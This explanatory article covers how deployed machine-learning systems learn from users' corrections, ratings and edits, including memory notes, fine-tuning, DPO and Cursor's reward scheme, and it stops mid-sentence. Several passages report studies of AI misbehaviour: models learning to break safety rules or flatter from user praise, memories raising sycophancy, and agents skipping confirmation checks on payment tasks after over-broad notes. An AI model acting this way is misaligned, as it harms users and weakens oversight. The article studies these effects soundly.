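# Human feedback and corrections as ongoing input to deployed machine-learning systems

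## What does it mean to correct a deployed model rather than decide in its place?

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after deployment. Document archives, code editors and recommendation services record what users do with each result, and developers use those records to train the next version. Users mostly refile a misfiled letter or reject a wrong line of code to get their own work done, but the record of the correction also changes how the system handles later letters and code. Researchers have studied such arrangements since the early 2000s, under names such as interactive machine learning and human-in-the-loop learning.

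A *model* here is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its *weights*, a large set of numbers, determine its output for a given input. During *training*, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. A company *deploys* a model when it uses it on real cases. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

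A *feedback signal* is anything a person does, such as deleting a wrong label, that a system records and uses as evidence of how good its output was. A *correction*, such as replacing the wrong label with the right one, carries more information because it shows what the output should have been.

### One misfiled bank statement

Paperless-ngx is a program for archiving scanned paperwork. Its *Advanced Topics* explains that users can let a neural network (a common type of model) tag new documents based on the tags people have put on earlier ones. Suppose the program tags a bank statement with the firm's old account when it belongs to a new one. A clerk corrects the tag and takes the document out of the inbox. By default, the program checks once an hour whether anything in the archive has changed, and if so, it retrains the network on the current archive. The updated network may then tag the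 next statement from the new account correctly.

In a *learning loop*, a model produces an output, a person reacts to it, and the system records the reaction as a signal and uses it to update the model. The updated model then produces a new output, and the cycle repeats.

Refiling the first statement corrected that statement immediately, but whether it changes how later ones are filed depends on the rest of the archive. According to Paperless-ngx, the network will probably not learn to recognize a correspondent who appears on one document in a thousand, and it cannot learn a tag such as "TODO", because nothing in a page's text corresponds to it. The network also needs counterexamples. If every document in an archive comes from either "Webshop" or "Bank", it will assign one of the two to any new document, whoever sent it. Deciding in the model's place therefore settles one case, whereas correcting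 the model adds evidence about similar cases, and a single piece of evidence may have very little effect.

The program's network ignores documents that are still in the inbox, which is meant to ensure that it learns only from documents with correct tags. But the rule guarantees only that somebody took each document out of the inbox. If a clerk clears fifty documents at once without checking them, the network will learn from all fifty sets of tags, including any that are wrong.

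Other products make correcting the model a separate job. Microsoft's *Continuously improve your model (preview)* describes a trial feature of AI Builder, a tool that extracts data from business documents. The model attaches a confidence score to each field it reads, and an office can set a rule that, for example, sends any document whose "Total" field scores below 0.7 to a separate store. The model's owner later opens the store, picks the documents that could improve the model, tags them by hand and retrains it, possibly long after the office has dealt with those documents.

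### Four roles

Take an invoice awaiting payment. A person can have four different roles in what happens to it:

- Deciding alone. An accountant reads the invoice and approves or refuses the payment, with no model involved.
- Acting as *final judge*. A model proposes an answer, the accountant sees it, and the accountant makes the binding decision on each invoice.
- Supplying feedback. The model's output takes effect by default, and the accountant's reactions go into a record from which the model learns.
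- Supervising in aggregate. A manager looks at error rates or a sample of the log, then changes a threshold or orders retraining, without handling individual invoices.

People blur the boundary between judging and supplying feedback more often than any other. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, draw it according to who controls the decision. In their example of feedback, a person flags unsuitable videos in a recommendation service, which uses the flag when it selects what to show. In their example of decision-making, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury. A program points out that the patient has diabetes, and the physician either changes the prescription or explains that the acute pain matters more. The physician could still treat the patient without the program, but there would be no recommendations without the recommendation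 service.

Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the machine decides and the person feeds it information. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use it for nearly the reverse, a process that cannot produce any decision without a person's contribution. They call that person a gate, and they call someone who can step in, but whose absence would not stop the process, a switch. The difference can depend on one software setting. An operator is a gate if the computer acts only with their approval, and a switch if the computer gives them a short time to object before it acts.

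The gate test is the more useful of the two for sorting real systems. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection under automation, describing it as a machine that flags suspicious transactions and people who confirm them. If nothing happens to a flagged transaction until someone confirms it, that person is a final judge, even though the system is listed as automation. If the bank blocks the card first and has someone check afterward, that person is reviewing an action already taken.

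Baum and Laux also describe people who review a system's logs daily or weekly and respond by adjusting its parameters or triggering retraining. These reviewers supervise decisions in aggregate and can influence only future ones. This description does not quite cover ordinary users when the suggestions they reject end up in next week's training data. These users do not intend to intervene, which is a good reason to give the feedback role its own name.

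A single workflow can include several of these roles. In a document-processing design from Microsoft, a reviewer acts as the final judge, approving, rejecting or correcting the extracted data when a case needs approval. A manager can supervise the whole process through dashboards of processing times and approval rates, without opening a document.

### One click in two roles

The people who make the final decision about a model's output often also help train the model. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes systems that record whether people accept, modify or reject each output and use the record to improve the model, while people still make the final decision. The clerk's retagging likewise put one statement in its right place and added one example to the training data.

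Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions programmers accept. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key, so the same keystroke inserts the code and supplies training data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. "RL" is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the actions include showing a particular suggestion and showing nothing. A *reward* is a number that the developers assign to an output. In the simplest version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a positive number, a rejected one earns a negative number, and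 showing nothing earns zero. Training then makes the actions that brought high reward more probable.

A user's response to a model's output can be sensible for the task but misleading as feedback. For example, a programmer may accept a flawed code suggestion because repairing it is quicker than typing the whole thing. Treating that acceptance as approval would overstate the quality of the suggestion.

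*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) notes that people may not know they are giving implicit feedback, which a system reads from their ordinary behaviour. One tool in the review tracks the rows that people add to or remove from a data table, and uses those repairs to improve how it combines data sources. The paper also reports that the developers of another system see it as one sign of success when people forget they are feeding information to an algorithm. That is a fair standard for someone who has a table to clean, but an odd one for someone who wants to know what they are teaching, and to whom.

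The click is also a binding decision for that file or invoice, but as training data it is one item among many, and the developer chooses how to use it. Baum and Laux raise a related worry about people who are a necessary step in a process and are also supposed to oversee it. As these people become familiar with the work, they can lose critical distance and become prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Baum and Laux propose a partly organisational remedy, in which an independent person oversees the process at the aggregate level, where the front-line reviewer's habits would show up as a pattern.

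### How long a correction lasts

A user who corrects a chatbot during a conversation usually changes only the model's input, not its weights. The correction affects the model's answers as long as it stays in the input, but the next conversation starts without it unless the product saves it.

Some products save feedback for the user who gave it. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Marcel writes in *Learning and feedback* that Paperarchive, a small document-filing service, records changes of sender, category and tag, reuses the patterns for similar documents, and keeps the learning data private to the account.

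A correction reaches everyone when the developer trains it into weights that all users share. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor does this with Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Each round starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models take in and produce) from users' sessions with the current version. The team converts the users' responses into rewards, computes new weights, tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and then releases it. A round takes about five hours, so complaints made in the morning can change the model that other programmers use that afternoon, including those who have never complained.

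A correction trained into a model's weights reaches only the people who use that copy of the model. Paperless-ngx also retrains a network, but on one archive's documents, so a clerk's correction reaches only the colleagues who use that archive. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fall between a model for one archive and a model shared by everyone. The person making a correction usually cannot tell from the screen who else it will affect.

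### Where the idea came from

Before machine-learning systems could respond quickly to feedback, people gave that feedback in meetings. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists sorted protein structures into groups and presented the results to a team of biochemists. The biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the settings for the next meeting. The project's leader found this so laborious that he and his colleagues wrote new algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

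Amershi and colleagues credit Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to the study of human-computer interaction in 2003. In Fails and Olsen's program, Crayons, a user brushed paint over parts of a photograph to mark, say, skin and background. The program trained a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) and showed how it would divide the whole picture, and the user then painted over the mistakes. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, by Fails and Olsen, says the program was meant for people who wanted to design interfaces that respond to a camera but lacked the skills to program one. Knox's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce pages from the 2003 paper showing that twenty images of 77,000 pixels each could yield over a million training examples. In practice the number stayed around 100,000, because designers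 painted only the pixels that needed correcting.

In 2014, Amershi and colleagues defined interactive machine learning by its updates, which come immediately after the user's input, affect one aspect of the model and change it only a little. Other researchers had already let people provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, users taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding it with a drag of the mouse, and a longer drag gave a larger reward. Machine teaching, which Natarajan and colleagues trace to 2017 work by Patrice Simard and others, focused on improving teachers rather than learning algorithms. It borrowed programming practices, such as breaking a problem into parts and tracking versions, so that an expert in another field could build a model without a large data set.

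Reinforcement learning from human feedback then brought human judgement into the training of large language models. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential case from 2020, in which researchers showed people pairs of machine-written summaries and recorded which one they preferred. The researchers trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as the reward for training the summariser. People gave this feedback during training, so the method does not by itself make a deployed system learn from its users. Wang and colleagues warn that user feedback can mislead, so updating a live dialogue system directly is risky, and it can be safer to collect a large batch of feedback first.

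It is hard to say how common the full loop has become. Samu, Seum and Islam (2026), in *From Automation to Collaboration*, state that the usual workflow for language systems still rarely takes in structured user feedback after release. They give no count, and Wang and colleagues made a very similar complaint five years earlier. When Cursor's engineers wrote about Tab, they also called their own practice unusual, because most providers trained on fixed data sets or used paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Investors expect a market for the full loop. *The plural of intelligence*, a sales page from the start-up Noeri, announces $110 million in funding for AI systems that companies build from their own data, and promises that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson".

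## What kinds of feedback do people give, and how much does each teach?

How much a model can learn from its users depends first on how they respond to its mistakes. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video described as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" when the person is carrying paper towels. A viewer can answer "no", mark "bags of books" as wrong, replace those words, or write a new description. All four responses show that the description is wrong, but "no" doesn't identify which part is wrong, and only the last two provide the correct object.

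### Accepting, rating and choosing

Accepting or rejecting an output is the easiest kind of feedback to give, because users have to do one or the other to get on with their work. It is also the least informative, since a rejection doesn't show what was wrong or what would have been right. Sometimes it isn't even clear what the user meant by the click. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool in which an AI model comments on research papers and users click "resolve" when they have dealt with a comment. Users resolved 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so some of them were probably clicking to get rid of comments they disagreed with. A developer who counted every resolved comment as useful would therefore reward some comments that users had voted down.

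A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a deliberate judgement, so it shows more clearly whether the user approved. But it takes an extra click that doesn't help with the user's task, and it still gives no reason. Of the comments that users of the review tool voted down, 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. A thumbs-down doesn't distinguish a false alarm, which is an error, from a nitpick, which may be correct but not worth raising, even though the two need different fixes.

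In a comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same request and marks one as better, which produces a *preference pair*. The person has to read two outputs instead of one, and the pair doesn't show whether the preferred output was good. Samu and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues in which ranking questions reduced a model's errors more than requests for labels did. The method needed up to 85% fewer interactions with people. But the tests were simulations built on judgements of sentiment and image attractiveness, where ranking is more natural than it would be for invoices.

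A label names the right category, such as the correct tag for a bank statement. If the answer comes from a fixed list, a label is a complete correction, though it gives no reason for the choice. The labeller has to know the categories and examine the item, and a suggestion on the screen can sway them. In another experiment that Samu and colleagues describe, AI suggestions made labellers more confident and their labels more alike, but did not save time. The results suggested anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

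### Explaining, editing and taking over

A comment explains in words what is wrong, and a single comment can cover many cases. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 26 non-experts the images a classifier had sorted correctly and incorrectly, and asked them to describe what the failures had in common. In the paper's example, a model should tell squares from ovals but relies on colour, and the user types "red" after noticing that it gets the red squares wrong. A second model, which measures how well a text matches an image, finds the other images that fit the description, and the system retrains the classifier with more or less emphasis on them. Participants needed only a few minutes, and accuracy on the group of images the classifier handled worst rose by 17.1% on average.

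Those participants worked with data sets that had well-known flaws. ImageNet, a large public collection of images, was a harder test because nobody had listed its flaws in advance. An expert used the system to find 31 groups of ImageNet images that the model handled badly, and retraining raised average accuracy on those groups from 21.1% to 28.7%.

People often struggle to put their comments into words. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots and similar assistants. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Others resorted to requests such as "Improve the flow", which don't specify what would count as an improvement.

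People can mark a faulty region, such as three words in a sentence or a patch of an image, without having to explain what is wrong with it. The mark shows where the fault is but not how to correct it, and two people may disagree about where the fault begins and ends.

A full edit gives developers both the faulty version and the repaired one, so they can also use it as a preference pair. But it doesn't show which changes fixed an error and which were a matter of taste, and the person has to do part of the model's work. Designers can also sketch the change they want, and researchers have compared this form of feedback with rankings, comments and revisions.

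When people take over, they discard the output and do the work themselves. This could teach a model more than anything else on the list, because the finished work is a complete demonstration of what the person wanted. But the system often never records it. Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described restarting the conversation, trying another company's model, or finishing by hand because "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting".

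The first system then records only that the user stopped writing, and satisfied users stop writing too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 complaints to a Chinese AI assistant and found that over 83% of the conversations ended straight after a poor reply to the complaint. A developer who treats silence as approval will therefore count some of the worst failures as successes.

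### Few people press the buttons

Ratings are less useful than they could be because people rarely give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, over nine weeks. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, rated fewer than 2% of its reports. Users of the paper-review tool voted on 2.5% of its comments. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant.

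Nam and colleagues attribute the lack of feedback to low motivation, because people do not want to interrupt their work to press a button. Some people don't know they can give feedback. "I didn't know it was possible", said one of the five inexperienced users Sharma and colleagues interviewed. Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface with aids for giving feedback and had 20 people use both it and ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids, so product design is at least part of the problem.

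The few people who give ratings are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that raters select themselves and may rate very good and very bad conversations more often than others. The balance of praise and complaint also varies considerably with the product and how it is measured. Votes in the review tool were 407 up and 283 down. At Google, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message, and it classed about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

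Users' ordinary behaviour provides far more feedback than their explicit ratings. In the sessions with 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Haddad and colleagues also found that clicks on links to papers were a better predictor than thumbs ratings of whether users would return to Asta.

Feedback inferred from people's behavior or tone can be misread. People may repeat a request because the answer was bad or because they want a second version, and they may share an answer to recommend it or to complain about it. When Nam and colleagues first measured the tone of programmers' messages, their method often misread pasted error messages as signs of unhappy users, so they added a step to separate the programmers' own words from the logs. The revised method agreed with human readers on 75% of a checked sample. Even a correct reading captures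 only how the programmer felt, and a programmer can be annoyed by a right answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

### Four formats on one task

Richer feedback takes more effort to give, and Shahriari and colleagues measured both the effort and the benefit. Participants had half an hour to check up to 100 short video clips against written descriptions, half of which contained errors. The 136 people in the final sample had a median age of 20 and received course credit. Each person used only one feedback format: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing free text.

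The researchers then fine-tuned two vision-language models, which take in images and text, to decide whether a description fits its video. They trained separate versions with each kind of feedback and one with none.

| Feedback | Time per answer | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Shortest | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | Longer | 80% | 57% |
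| Wrong words replaced | Longest (no clear difference from free text) | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Longest (no clear difference from replacing) | 90% | 75% |

Free text did best with both models, and replacing words came second. A yes or no came within four points of replacing words and took much less time. Marking words took longer than a yes or no, but was no more accurate with one model and less accurate with the other. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people disagree about which words are wrong, and that this adds noise to the training data.

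The test set had only ten clips, so the exact gaps are not reliable. The prompts also placed the person's feedback next to the description and then asked whether the description was accurate. A model could therefore score well by repeating the person's verdict, without getting any better at judging videos.

The results on effort are based on much more data, and they are evidence against long sessions of free text. Free text earned the highest quality scores for the first three quarters of the half hour, but fell below both marking and replacing in the last quarter. The researchers based the scores on how many parts of each description a person handled correctly. They also gave extra points for adding correct details, which favoured free text.

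Shahriari and colleagues also tried collecting feedback that takes little effort to give and having a language model expand it into full sentences. Expanding word replacements raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but expanding yes/no answers lowered it from 65% to 26%. A "no" doesn't indicate what the right description is, so the language model often made up a plausible but wrong one.

### Complaints in ordinary conversation

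Chatbot users also give feedback in their next message, without pressing anything. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, separate praise from four kinds of negative feedback:

- Rephrasing: the user asks for the same thing again in different words.
- Pointing out an error without correcting it, as in "that date is wrong".
- Pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, as in "the meeting is on Thursday, not Tuesday".
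- Asking for clarification: the user asks for information that the answer should have included.

Such feedback is common in long conversations. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations message by message and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Very little of it was praise. When they had the language model GPT-4o-mini search the same conversations, it found only about 36% of the feedback. Missed feedback may help explain why estimates differ so widely. A data set that Sharma and colleagues cite, drawn from a million ChatGPT conversations, contains feedback in fewer than 4% of them.

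Praise is a particularly difficult signal to train on. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were lower in quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and thanked it when it did. Training a model to repeat whatever users thank it for would teach it to break those rules when asked, much as training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach it to flatter users.

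### Is this feedback any use for training?

Because of that problem, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They took answers that users had criticised and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each. It was given the original answer and the complaint for one replacement, and only the original request for the other. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, compared the two. The replacement written with the complaint scored higher 19% of the time when the reward model got only the original request as context, and 48% of the time when it also got the complaint. Using the complaint therefore gave no advantage, even on the more favourable test.

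Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the replacement answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, training on the answers informed by complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, it gave worse scores in all four. The largest gap was between 31.8 after training with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench's requests, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. They conclude that feedback from conversations is a noisy source of training data.

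Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They began with real complaints and discarded those that reflected one person's circumstances. For example, if somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the next person to ask may not want a vegan one. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would improve the answer for everyone. They then had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise 1,000 criticised answers, with and without the complaint.

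The large model fixed the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For the small model, the share rose from 26% to 53%. The large model's 70% is more informative than these gains, which are to be expected, because it shows that a strong model can find most of these faults on its own, leaving less for the user to add.

These rates are also less reliable than they look, because another AI model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed poorly with those of human checkers. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

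Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a second experiment, where the researchers knew what the errors were because they had planted them. They had a model damage good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. They also had it write feedback in the style of a hurried user, at three levels of detail. The small model repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when given a description of the problem, and 81% when given the fix. The large model repaired 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. Both models repaired more errors as the feedback became more detailed, but the small model improved far more.

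### The AI judge's blind spot

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, because people are slow and expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had one such judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare revisions made with and without feedback, but did not show it the complaint. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

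These percentages depend on the same unreliable check of what counts as fixed, so the results on planted errors are better evidence. For those errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in 81% of cases for the small model but only 55% for the large one.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a model has trouble recognising a repair it could not have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers, it picked the repaired one 88% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback to do so. The second is that a model with no complaint to work on spends more of its revision on tone and layout, which the judge tends to reward.

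Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked 26 models to judge whether the user had been satisfied in each of 2,000 exchanges, half of which had been satisfying. Every model overestimated how often users were satisfied. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the satisfying exchanges and 62% of the unsatisfying ones, while DeepSeek V3 recognised nearly all the satisfying ones but only 12% of the unsatisfying ones. A model that Hong and colleagues trained on users' own feedback recognised 72% of the unsatisfying exchanges, more than any of the 26, so users' reactions evidently contain information that general-purpose models miss.

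That makes the negative results of Liu and colleagues less certain, because they relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as a judge. It doesn't overturn them, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers and didn't train any. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a model on complaints and have people who know what the complaints were score it. Until then, a developer who lets an AI judge choose between two versions of a model may discard the one that fixed what users complained about.

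## How does a correction change the model?

Suppose an AI assistant drafts an email to a client that opens with "Hey", and the user changes the greeting to "Dear Ms Okafor" before sending it. The developer now has the request, the draft and the edited version. The assistant could save a note about greetings and read it before writing the next email. The developer could also use the edit to adjust the model's weights. There are several ways to calculate the adjustment, and the model can learn quite different things from the same edit depending on the method.

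### Saving a note

The program can save a correction as a note without changing the model's weights. The note contains either the exchange or a short lesson that the model writes, such as "Use a formal greeting with clients". When a new request comes in, the program searches for related notes and adds them to the model's input. The correction takes effect immediately, and a user who can see the note can also delete it.

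The note may be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that recommended audiobooks read by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. LangMem, a tool that writes such notes, still recorded that the user preferred author-narrated audiobooks, and the assistant then cited this preference to explain a decision.

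The search may also return notes unrelated to the request. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models then give the notes more weight than the user's question, even after adjusting for length. In tests of sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the evidence), *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 19.3% without stored memories and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with them.

Even a reasonable request can lead a model to write a note that makes it skip necessary checks later. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about the session. The researchers then started new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing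 where a payment goes. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

A rating model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But careful wording would not solve the whole problem. The two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs when they received the raw transcript instead of a note, even though the transcript showed that the user had been talking about a trivial chore. Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke these failures, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

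It is also unclear how much stored feedback helps with new work. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, compared several methods on MemoryBench, which gives a system simulated feedback on some tasks and then tests it on others. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 points with no memory, 48.8 and 49.0 with two simple search methods, and between 43.0 and 47.5 with four purpose-built memory systems. All six methods also lowered a second model's average. This is a hard test for stored notes, which are probably more useful when the same user makes a similar request again.

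Notes also take up room in the input. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models played small text games without being told the rules and wrote down lessons from their attempts. Their success rate rose as the lessons accumulated, then levelled off. The researchers next trained the lessons into the weights, so the models no longer needed to read them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one model solved 7.5% of the boards with no lessons, 18.2% with the lessons in its input, and 21.4% after training. The feedback came from the game rather than from people, but the experiment shows that stored notes can later be used to change the weights.

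### Training on the edited text

The most direct way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on the user's version. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. During fine-tuning, the training program goes through the edited email and checks, at each position, how probable the model considered the token that the user's version has there:

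loss = −Σ log π(next token | request, tokens so far)

π is the policy's probability for each token, and Σ sums over all the tokens. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At 0.5, it adds only about 0.7. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the edited email more probable.

The rejected "Hey" doesn't appear in this calculation. It becomes less likely only because "Dear" becomes more likely and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Training also teaches the model to imitate every word the user left alone, including those in a clumsy sentence the user had no time to repair.

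Fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the quality of the training text. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on uncorrected assistant replies from real conversations. Some replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. After fine-tuning, the model's win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions about things like length and format.

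### Turning the edit into a comparison

The developer can instead treat the edit as a preference pair, with the user's version marked as better than the draft. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on such pairs without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needs. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss for each pair:

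loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The terms mean the following:

- x is the request, y⁺ is the edited email and y⁻ is the draft.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole text, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- π₀ is the same probability from a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before this training began.
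- log[π/π₀] shows how training has changed the probability of a text. It is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the text has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely.
- β is a number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here the result is the model's implied probability that a person would prefer the edited email.

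Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the edited email and halved that of the draft. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.139. Applying σ gives 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The formula comes from the same goal as the older method, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from the original model. The ideal policy for that goal gives each text a probability proportional to π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

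r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a total over all possible answers and is impractical to compute. But Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of a person preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both texts, so it cancels out. This leaves only probabilities that the two copies of the model can supply, and a separate reward model becomes unnecessary.

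Each training step makes the edited email more likely and the draft less likely. The step is larger for pairs where the model still ranks the draft above the edited email. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

DPO does penalise "Hey", but it can also make the edited email less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall while both texts become less likely, as long as the draft's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other texts, which nobody has judged.

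*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of an edit. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A larger model played a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. One version of this user edited the text to meet every preference, and another met only some of them each time. After training, the researchers measured how much the thorough user still had to edit, as a fraction of the text's length.

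| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning on thorough edits removed over 40% of the user's work on summaries, but fine-tuning on partial edits removed almost none. Misra and colleagues had predicted this from theory, since a model trained to imitate half-repaired text learns to produce it. DPO assumes only that the edit was an improvement, and it did better than fine-tuning when the edits were partial. With thorough edits to summaries, though, it left the user with more work than no training. The DPO-trained models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had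 to cut off the repetition before scoring.

Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but it barely helped with emails after partial edits. Another method kept all the trained versions and gradually shifted towards whichever one the user edited least. It didn't come first in any column, but it avoided the worst results about as well as the combined loss did. All the users were simulated, so the table is better evidence of when each method fails than of how much work a real office would save.

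### Rewarding accepted suggestions

If users only accept or reject an output, the developer has no better text to imitate. In the simplified version of the scheme for Cursor's Tab, Jackson and colleagues set the reward at +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer would accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

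0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

For p = 0.4 the expected reward is +0.15, so showing the suggestion is better than staying silent. For p = 0.2 it is −0.05, so showing nothing is better. The rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions thus set a threshold of 25%, which amounts to a decision by Cursor that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

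An older way to do this is to leave the model alone and filter its output. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous one. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to stay silent, and for this it used a policy gradient:

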